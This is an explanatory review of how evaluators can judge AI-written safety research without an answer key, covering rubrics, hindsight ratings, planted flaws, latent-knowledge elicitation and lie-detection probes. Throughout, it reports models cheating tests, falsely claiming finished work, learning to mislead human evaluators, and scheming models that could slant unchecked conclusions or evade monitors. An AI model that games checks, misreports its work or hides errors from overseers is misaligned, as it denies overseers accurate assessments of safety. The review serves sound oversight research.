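Training on such verdicts increases the share of remaining errors that are subtle. Suppose a batch of research contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers penalise it.

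| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught by reviewers | Missed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After training | 10 | 90 | 18 | 82 |

The research now contains half as many errors. But the number that reviewers catch has fallen by 82%, while the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. A developer who judged progress by the reviewers' reports would be far too optimistic. The example also makes a favorable assumption about training, which is that subtle errors never raise the score, although the false sentence about older patients did.

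Like other reward hacking, all of this can happen without any intent to deceive, and therefore without scheming, which Bowkis and colleagues define as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective.

Human researchers make mistakes and write to please reviewers too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI agents:

- Training optimises an agent's work for approval more heavily than a human career does.
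- Agents make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer may not think to look for this.
- Agents with the same parameters and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.
- They produce more research than people can read carefully, and some of their future arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow.

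In most sciences, later work corrects errors that reviewers miss. Physicists abandoned the aether theory because they could test its consequences. In safety research on very capable models, however, an overly optimistic assessment could lead to a catastrophic deployment before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these research tasks well the first time. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or split the hard tasks into parts that people can judge, but the paper describes open problems with both approaches.

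The paper argues this point without reporting new experiments. Its evidence about current models comes from work on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes misrepresent their work when they can't do what was asked. But they cover only behavior that the developers caught, so they don't measure how many errors go undetected. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch. AI research may plausibly contain more hidden errors than human research, but nobody has measured whether it does.

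### Ten reassuring studies

An assessment can be wrong even when every study in it is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming. All ten may rest on the same theory of how models behave, so an error in that theory would undermine them all.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous. If the model is safe, every study reassures us. If it is dangerous, each study still reassures us with probability 0.5. When the studies are independent, the chance that a dangerous model passes all ten is

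0.5^10 = 1/1024

After ten reassuring results, Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous) = (1/1024) / (1 + 1/1024) ≈ 0.1%

Now add a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all ten reassure us whether or not the model is safe. A dangerous model can then pass because of the flaw, or by luck if there is no flaw:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1024) ≈ 0.101

P(dangerous) = 0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

The remaining risk is more than ninety times as high as it seemed, and running more studies of the same kind hardly reduces it.

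| Reassuring studies | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

A flaw in the theory the studies share barely matters when there is one study, but by the tenth it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. A single investigation of that theory could therefore be worth more than another hundred studies that assume it. If the investigation cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1.1%. If it raised the chance to 30%, the risk would be about 23%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw, which someone has to judge without an answer key.

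Unanimous evidence can make us less confident. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyses police line-ups where every witness identifies the same suspect. In its model, a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be innocent as guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. A fair line-up would almost never produce ten identifications out of ten, so the unanimity suggests that the line-up was biased.

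Our ten studies don't show this reversal because we assumed that a safe model always passes, but real tests sometimes fail safe models. If a safe model passed each sound study only 80% of the time, the risk would fall to about 24% after five reassuring results and then rise to about 34% after ten, so a perfect record across all ten should worry an evaluator.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine model judges made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Developers can allow for overlaps they know about, such as two papers that use the same technique. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that other connections may be unknown, and that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. An agent could pick out a few key papers for people to combine by hand, but people would then have to trust the agent's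 choice.

### Evaluators without an answer key

People can be misled even on questions with clear answers if they don't know those answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers and gave each 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, with a warning that it was usually but not always right. They stated their confidence again, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.

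GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who received its research questions were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups could have done about as well by accepting the model's answers. For the twelve problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts later judged only 39% of its research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

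Participants' confidence in the model's answer kept rising after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was correct.

That inference is sound only to the extent that the research would have exposed an error. Suppose we are 75% confident in the model's answer, and 20 minutes of research would refute one wrong answer in ten and never refute a right one. Finding no refutation should then raise our confidence only to about 77%. People who find a refutation should have no confidence left, so average confidence across the wrong answers should fall to about 69%, but in the experiment it rose. Participants may have given too much weight to supporting details, as Recchia and colleagues suggest, or they may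 have found misleading information online about those particular questions, and either would be a problem for an evaluator.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with an unreliable model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants did best when they exchanged few messages with the model. This fits a simple strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model is right on 75% of any subset. The person would score 65% by guessing the rest and 82.5% by deferring to the model, which would score 75% alone. The pair does better than either alone, even though the person hasn't caught any errors on questions they couldn't already answer. The benefit disappears as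 models overtake people on more questions. The reading questions showed no such pattern, so deference may explain only part of the original result.

These participants were not experts, the model was old, and its errors were accidental. The study tested simple forms of assistance on two-choice questions, and Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little from it about more elaborate methods. A model trained against such evaluators might mislead them more.

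The best-known evidence for that possibility is the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing. The effect appeared in all three set-ups. In the second version of the reading task, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, and in programming it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

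*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code and seriously qualifies its findings. It reports that the reading tasks cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model didn't see the story at all. The model being trained could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no basis for scoring correctness. When Fluri and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training and the reward hacking disappeared.

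The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. With the newer model, reward hacking did not appear even when they removed the full stories again, though the model then learned very little. Missing text may therefore not be the whole explanation. The original team defends its design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. The team says that shortened inputs are common when computing power is limited, and that it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

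Fluri and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The reading experiments illustrate what can happen when the evaluator lacks the facts needed to tell a right answer from a persuasive one, but they are poor evidence of how strongly ordinary training produces the effect.

### Can people judge open-ended work well enough?

People have long managed to evaluate open-ended scientific work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that much empirical safety research resembles normal science, and that humanity's good record of evaluating normal science should make us more optimistic about evaluating this research too. Evaluators can also check a research paper's statistics, code and citations separately.

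AI reviewers are already quite good at finding some kinds of errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best single system caught 71 of the errors, and all of them together caught 93, far more than the quarter to a third that human reviewers found in the earlier trials (which used different papers and errors). The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A helper can compare a stated number with its source, but it has to work out that something is missing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how much sound work the systems would have flagged.

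The planted errors also weren't selected to get past these reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in some adversarial set-ups. The two experiments differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but a high detection rate on ordinary mistakes doesn't guarantee a high one on work designed to pass.

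Some judgements remain hard even after the work is split up. For example, experts may disagree about how far results from a small model apply to a larger one, even after they have verified every number in the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

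History supports Carlsmith's optimism less than it first seems to. Reviewers often misjudged individual papers, and science progressed partly because later experiments exposed the mistakes. This gives us reason to trust people's evaluation of research whose predictions can be tested soon and safely, but much less reason to trust their evaluation when the first verdict has to be right.

A cautious evaluator could discount AI-generated research without knowing where its errors are. This should prevent some overconfidence, but it would also lose much of the research's value. The evaluator also needs to know how much to discount the research. In the example of the ten studies, the right amount depended on the chance of a shared flaw, which nobody could look up.

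The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues better supports the view that experts can judge open-ended work. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model usage for each of the two research questions. The agents did all the engineering but drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. The original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and confidently rejected both. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

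So experts can sometimes reach a clear verdict without an answer key. But these papers were plainly bad, and a good or subtly flawed paper would have been a harder test. Because the grading took days of expert time, Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The graders had also spent months on the same questions and knew the results of their own unpublished research, which the agents couldn't look up.

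## Which facts can be given to the evaluator and withheld from the model?

The graders in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues knew their own unpublished results, which gave them an advantage that didn't depend on being smarter than the model. Developers can create the same advantage on purpose by gathering facts about a task and showing them only to the evaluator.

Which facts would help depends on the claim. Suppose the model's review of forty blood-pressure studies makes the four claims below. (The review never states the second, but readers will assume it.)

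| Claim in the review | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The largest trial showed a benefit in patients over seventy. | A specialist's record of the trial's results |
| The review leaves out no relevant trial. | A list of the trials that a good review must mention |
| A trial due to report next year will show that the drug also works in patients with kidney disease. | The result of that trial |
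| On balance, the evidence justifies making the drug the first choice for new patients. | Nothing that anyone can look up |

### Reference solutions and guidelines

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) use "privileged information" to mean anything that a grading model sees and the models it grades do not, such as a worked solution or advice on what to look for. In their experiments, the grader read a question, two answers and the privileged information, then chose the better answer or called a tie.

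Human-written solutions helped a great deal on olympiad mathematics problems, which were very hard for the models of the time. Experts compared 136 pairs of answers, and Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each grader's verdicts followed the experts', on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.34 without the solutions and 0.71 with them. A simple program that checked only the final answers scored 0.60, so much of the improvement could come from knowing the final answer. The rest probably came from being able to judge partly correct reasoning.

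Guidelines also raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. However, the model had written some of these guidelines after seeing 20 rated examples from each relevant part of the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from learning what these particular raters liked.

Privileged information also failed to reduce the grader's bias toward its own answers. On a set of questions about images, the share of its errors that fitted this bias went from 43.3% to 45.5%, while the share that fitted a preference for heavy formatting fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. A misaligned grader could ignore the right answer even when it is given one.

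For the literature review, the reference could be a table of every trial's result, compiled by a specialist. With it, the grader would see at once that the sentence about older patients is false. Like the proof checker, a complete table doesn't need to be kept from the model, but a table that covers only some of the trials does.

The table can't show whether the recommendation at the end of the review is right. The specialist could write their own recommendation, but that would only be a second opinion. Somebody also has to read forty trial reports to fill in the table, which is much of the work the developers wanted the model to do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that human-written information is costly to produce at scale, and that a model asked to write it may pass on its own errors.

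### Rubrics for open-ended answers

A good review can take many forms, so comparing it with one reference review would penalise harmless differences. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead had a language model turn each reference answer into a rubric, a list of 7 to 20 criteria. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria a new answer meets. In the simplest version the score is

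score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, criteria about avoiding a common mistake 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3. Here is how a small rubric might score an honest draft and a false draft of the review.

| Criterion | Weight | Honest draft | False draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the largest trial's result in patients over seventy | 1.0 | Met | Met |
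| Gives the average effect across the studies | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Mentions side effects | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Makes no claims about patients whom no trial studied | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **0.90** | **1.00** |

The judge gives the false draft credit for the first criterion because the draft reports a result and the judge doesn't know the real one. If the criterion were "reports that the largest trial found no benefit in patients over seventy", the false draft would score only 0.66. So a rubric gives the judge an advantage on this claim only if somebody has written the fact into it.

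Gunjal and colleagues measured how much the expert's knowledge helps. They trained a small model on medical questions using several kinds of score, then tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In the rubric versions listed here, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up weights.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
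|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so it may favour models trained on rubrics.

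The results of Mahmoud and colleagues give reason to worry about this. On medical prompts, judges with the rubrics preferred the model trained with a strong grader 85.8% of the time, while judges without them preferred the original model 78.4% of the time. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something in the answer, and under 9% was for being correct or avoiding something. Someone writing a rubric can't list every way a review might mislead, even if they can list the trials it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

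Judges also make mistakes in applying a rubric. A panel of stronger models rejected 53,447 credits that judges had awarded. Of these, 36% were for answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% were for content that was missing or only implied, and 29% were for something related to what the criterion asked for. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a direct test for credit given to missing or implied content: delete the supporting passage from an answer and grade it again. Sometimes the judge still awards the credit. Removing that credit can change whether training reinforces the answer or discourages it.

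Hiding the rubric from the model gives only limited protection. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's ordinary answers with the ones it gave when they showed it the rubric. With a strong grader, the two became steadily more alike during training, although the model had received only scores. Developers want this if the rubrics describe good work, but a model can also learn from its scores what rubrics usually leave out. *Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the model doesn't keep optimising for the same list. This makes the check harder to anticipate, but it can't add a criterion that nobody thought of.

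Finished papers can supply rubrics for grading research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had one model extract a research goal and ten criteria from each paper. A second model wrote a plan for reaching the goal, and a frozen copy of the second model graded it. The copy was no more capable than the model it graded, so its advantage came from the criteria and some general guidelines on what makes a plan good. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubrics.

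Nobody carried out the plans, so these percentages measure how promising they looked. Plans also grew much longer in early experiments, until Goel and colleagues limited their length. A rubric taken from one paper can also penalise other good approaches. In one example, the goal was to improve the documentation of software tools. One criterion called for trial and error that imitates how people learn to use a tool, so a sound plan that worked differently would have lost the point.

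### Outcomes that arrive after the work

An evaluator can also wait to see the outcome before rating the model. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant knows the features of several products, and the customer has to ask about them. If customers rate the assistant as soon as the conversation ends, it can raise its rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. *RLHS* instead collected ratings after simulating the purchase and revealing whether the product met the customer's requirement. Language models played the customers during training, and 200 people then tried the resulting assistants.

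| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the customer's choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The true value is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. People's immediate ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, though one assistant left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

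Hindsight works here because the assistant can change what a customer expects from a television but not what the television does. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes also work, even if they are inaccurate, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant then gains nothing by creating false hopes. But a scheming model shouldn't run the simulation, because it could invent outcomes that suit its goal whatever the assistant said.

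In the test with people, customers who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have blamed an assistant that talked them out of a good purchase. The same kind of information is missing when a research proposal is rejected. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

The prediction about kidney patients will have a real outcome next year, and the model can't influence it by writing well. But if the review gave the drug an 80% chance of working and the trial fails, the estimate may still have been reasonable. An evaluator needs many such predictions to tell good judgement from luck, and resolving each one can take a lot of work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a small test on unpublished ideas in which expert researchers spent an average of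 103.4 hours implementing each of 35 ideas, or about 3,600 hours in total. This yielded 33 usable comparisons, and an AI system predicted the better method in 21 of them (63.6%). Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so the test did not clearly show that the system was better than chance.

### Finished research as an answer key

The evaluator can avoid the wait by using completed research that the model hasn't seen. In *ForeSci* (2026), a model receives a question and the literature published up to a certain date, but no web access. Only the evaluator has the later papers. For the literature review, the developers could find a kidney trial whose results were published after the model's training data ended and ask the model to predict them.

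*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) contains 25 tasks built from biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026. An AI agent receives the research question, finds and downloads the public data, and analyzes it. The agent passes if its main estimate falls within the published study's 95% confidence interval. If the study reported only an association, the agent has to match its direction and statistical significance.

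A fact can be new to a model and still be easy to guess. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its training data ended. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those that showed an effect. They then removed the findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict and also ran every remaining task without data or tools. Across eight models, the pass rate was still 24–51% without data, compared with 56–95% with it.

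This matters when an evaluator wants to know whether the model did the work. GPT-6 Astra passed 94.7% of tasks with data and 50.7% without. Suppose we think it equally likely that Astra analysed the data or simply guessed. A pass raises the probability that it did the analysis from 50% to only about 65%:

0.947 / (0.947 + 0.507) ≈ 0.65

A failure is more informative and lowers the probability to about 10%. A genuine analysis can still reach the published number by a faulty method, or give a different one because it used a defensible alternative method. Li and colleagues therefore describe their score as agreement with the published study, which may itself be wrong.

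Keys of this kind also won't stay hidden, because future models will train on the papers that contain the answers. In *InquiTree* (2026), all the models tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their training data ended than on earlier ones. The training data may have included the earlier answers, but the newer papers may also have been harder. Outsiders can't settle this for proprietary models, because they can't inspect the training data.

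A later date on a paper isn't a complete safeguard either, because an agent may find the answer while it works. Li and colleagues blocked web search and checked the date of every record their search tools returned, since the dates in the underlying databases were unreliable. For open-ended answers, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web to see whether an answer uses terms, methods or discoveries that didn't exist before the cutoff. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) proposes a stronger safeguard, recording the model and its forecasts before anyone collects the papers used to score them. This would rule out most leaks, but evaluators would again have to wait for those papers to appear.

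### Flaws planted in known places

Alternatively, the developers could take a review that a specialist has verified, change one trial's result, and delete another trial. They would then see whether a helper finds both changes without being told where they are. This would measure how well the helper notices false claims and omissions, though it wouldn't show whether a new review is accurate. The developers could also use the detection rate, which they need to work out how large a penalty would deter cheating.

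*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of this kind, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialist subjects. Some flaws are mistakes that models made on their own when answering questions chosen to be hard for them. Models inserted other flaws on request, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote these. Experts also wrote some flaws from scratch. Researchers can use the datasets to test assistants that write critiques and to run sandwiching experiments, in which the researchers have the answers but the evaluators do not.

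Recchia and colleagues score two abilities separately. The first is classifying a solution as correct or flawed. The second is finding the error that the experts identified in a flawed solution. The table gives the best model's result on each task. The first column uses the F1 score, which is 1 when a model labels every correct solution as correct and no flawed solution as correct.

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the actual flaw |
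|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Solutions to graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors | – | 40% |

An evaluator who only counts correct verdicts would miss the difference between the columns. A helper that rejects the false review because it sounds too confident reaches the right verdict, but it may accept the next false review if that one sounds modest. The last row matters for open-ended work because a sound recommendation can rest on a misread trial. Human experts named only 26% of the flaws in that row, so the task may be partly ambiguous.

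Planted flaws can also test judgements that seem hard to check, such as whether a research idea is new. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) takes papers that appeared after March 2026 and disguises each as a new proposal, at four levels of difficulty. A checker that calls one of these proposals new is wrong, since the paper already exists. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the disguises and ran the checks. A different model, or a person copying on purpose, might disguise an idea in ways that Sonnet wouldn't.

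That problem affects every planted flaw. Suppose a helper finds 8 of 10 planted errors in a review, along with 4 real errors. If it finds real errors at the same 80% rate, the review had about 5 and one remains. If it finds only 20% of real errors, the review had about 20 and 16 remain. The test results are identical in both cases. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted flaws may differ from those of deceptive models. A deceptive model will choose a falsehood that it predicts the helper will miss.

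### What success on the checkable parts says about the rest

An evaluator can learn about many claims by checking a few of the same kind. Suppose the review contains 300 factual claims and, once the model has submitted it, a specialist checks 30 of them at random. If 10% of the claims were false, the chance of finding no false ones would be about 0.9^30, or 4%. Since the model couldn't tell which claims the specialist would pick, finding none is good evidence that fewer than 10% are false. But it is poor evidence about any single claim. If only one claim is false, the specialist will miss it 90% of the time, and the review's conclusion may depend on it.

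A grader can also use checked facts to verify anything that follows from them. For example, someone who has checked the results of all forty studies can verify the average effect by checking the arithmetic. The recommendation to make the drug the first choice doesn't follow from the results alone, because it also depends on how much weight to give the disappointing result in older patients. Two specialists who agree on every number may disagree about that.

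A random check can't cover the recommendation either, because there is nothing to compare it with, and a capable model can recognize this. A reward-seeking model would have reason to get every number right and then recommend whatever reads best. The checked parts can even improve at the expense of the others. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges without the rubrics used a seven-point scale and rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness, but nearly one point lower for factual correctness and almost three points lower for conciseness.

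Developers might still hope that training on checkable work produces careful habits that carry over to work they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may become very good at predicting their results without learning to design such experiments. The developers also can't directly measure whether the skill carried over, because they would need to be able to judge the new experiments.

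They can test the idea on a smaller scale by training on one kind of task and testing on finished research of another kind. Goel and colleagues found that training on research plans in one field improved plans in others, although models using rubrics did the grading. Repeated successes would give some reason to expect a model's skill to carry over to work that nobody can check. They would be much weaker evidence about a scheming model, which could work carefully on every task that might have an answer key and slant only the final recommendation.

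Every advantage of this kind also depends on a person knowing the relevant fact. Suppose the model detects that most of the forty trials used the same faulty blood-pressure monitor, and no specialist has noticed. The reference table would contain the faulty results, no rubric would mention the monitor, and nobody would think to plant such an error. A later trial with better monitors might expose the problem, but until then nobody could give the evaluator this fact.

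## Can an evaluator draw out what models know without an answer key?

The model that detected the faulty blood-pressure monitors has the fact the evaluator needs, so the evaluator could try to extract it. But nobody can check the model's answer against a record, and a misaligned model may not answer truthfully. Researchers have tried training models to answer such questions, reading their internal computation and written reasoning, and comparing the answers of several models.

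### The diamond in the vault

In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can operate many devices in ways that people can't follow. A predictor generates the video that the vault's camera would record after a proposed sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some of those sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, or it couldn't have predicted that the camera would still show a diamond.

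The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Training could produce a direct translator, which translates the predictor's representation of the diamond's location into human terms, or a human simulator, which infers what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

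| Situation | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and nobody could detect the tampering | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters give identical answers on everything in the training data, so their scores give no reason to prefer the honest one. Mistakes in the data favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 training examples, the human simulator copies those mistakes and scores 20 examples higher than the direct translator.

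If asked whether the blood-pressure readings in the forty trials were reliable, a direct translator would say no, but a human simulator would say yes because every specialist believes they were. The problem therefore arises even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy the center's researchers had thought of, they could describe a model that would answer straightforward questions wrongly despite knowing better. They added that such models may never arise in practice, and most later work has examined how well particular methods do on existing models.

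### Labels that fit together

One approach avoids human answers altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training, and a pile of unlabelled examples, such as solutions to maths problems. Their algorithm labels a handful at random as true or false. It then adds or revises labels one at a time, looking for a set *D* with a high value of

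U(*D*) = α · P(*D*) − I(*D*)

P(*D*) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others (the sum of the log probabilities), I(*D*) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Without I(*D*), labelling every solution "true" would score very well, because each label would be easy to predict. The rule that two different answers to a problem can't both be true prevents this. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it produced.

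This method worked as well as training on the correct labels when tested on grade-school maths and on questions about common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdsourced labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The model was also 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. It scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

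These results are impressive, but the researchers could confirm them only because they had correct labels, or in the last case an established reward model, for comparison. The method also finds whatever concept best organises the examples for the model, which may not be the one the evaluator has in mind. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

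It is more worrying when a wrong concept stands out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested close relatives of this algorithm, along with methods that train on easy labelled tasks in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. They found no method that was reliable across the tests. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost all the methods produced labels that tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about arithmetic.

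For the literature review, "what specialists would say" could easily be such a concept. It is familiar to the model and internally consistent, and labels based on it would mark the blood-pressure readings as reliable. The developers would have no answer key to check those labels against, which is why Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures may be silent.

They did not test scheming models, and nothing in the method protects against them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain why. It treats debate, repeated self-training and the algorithm of Wen and colleagues as related ways of finding the behaviour to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. A model that lies consistently can satisfy that standard. Using the pretrained model may reduce the danger, because it has had less opportunity to learn that concealment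 is rewarded, but this relies on an unproven assumption about how goals arise.

### Reading the activations

An evaluator may be able to examine a model's internal computations instead of relying on its answers. As a model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from these activations whether the model is saying something it believes to be false.

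Researchers need examples of lies to train a probe, so they need to know what the model believes. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations in which the text nearly always shows what the model believes, for example because an assistant misreports a result from earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader could detect. In one test, two models had learned different hidden goals, and both denied having a goal that only one of them had learned. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe still caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

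The probe's AUROC was 99.5%, meaning it had a 99.5% chance of giving a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing would give 50%. Probes also scored 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks in which agents carried out hidden side tasks. These scores were slightly higher than those of the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions, and the probes took far fewer resources to run.

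Rates like these would transform the evaluator's position. With a 94% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate, the earlier penalty formula gives

(1 − 0.94) / (0.94 − 0.03) ≈ 0.07

so a penalty of less than a tenth of what the model could gain by lying would be enough to deter it. As with the weaker check, though, most flagged reviews would still be honest if deliberate falsehoods were rare.

A review that never mentions the faulty monitors might contain no false statements, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect misleading truths. The evaluator could get around this by asking "Did you leave out anything important?" and probing the model's "No". The researchers did something similar in the experiments with agents, where they asked after each step whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. On the benchmark with long episodes, however, general questions produced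 false alarms, and the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, which an evaluator can't do without knowing what the model is hiding.

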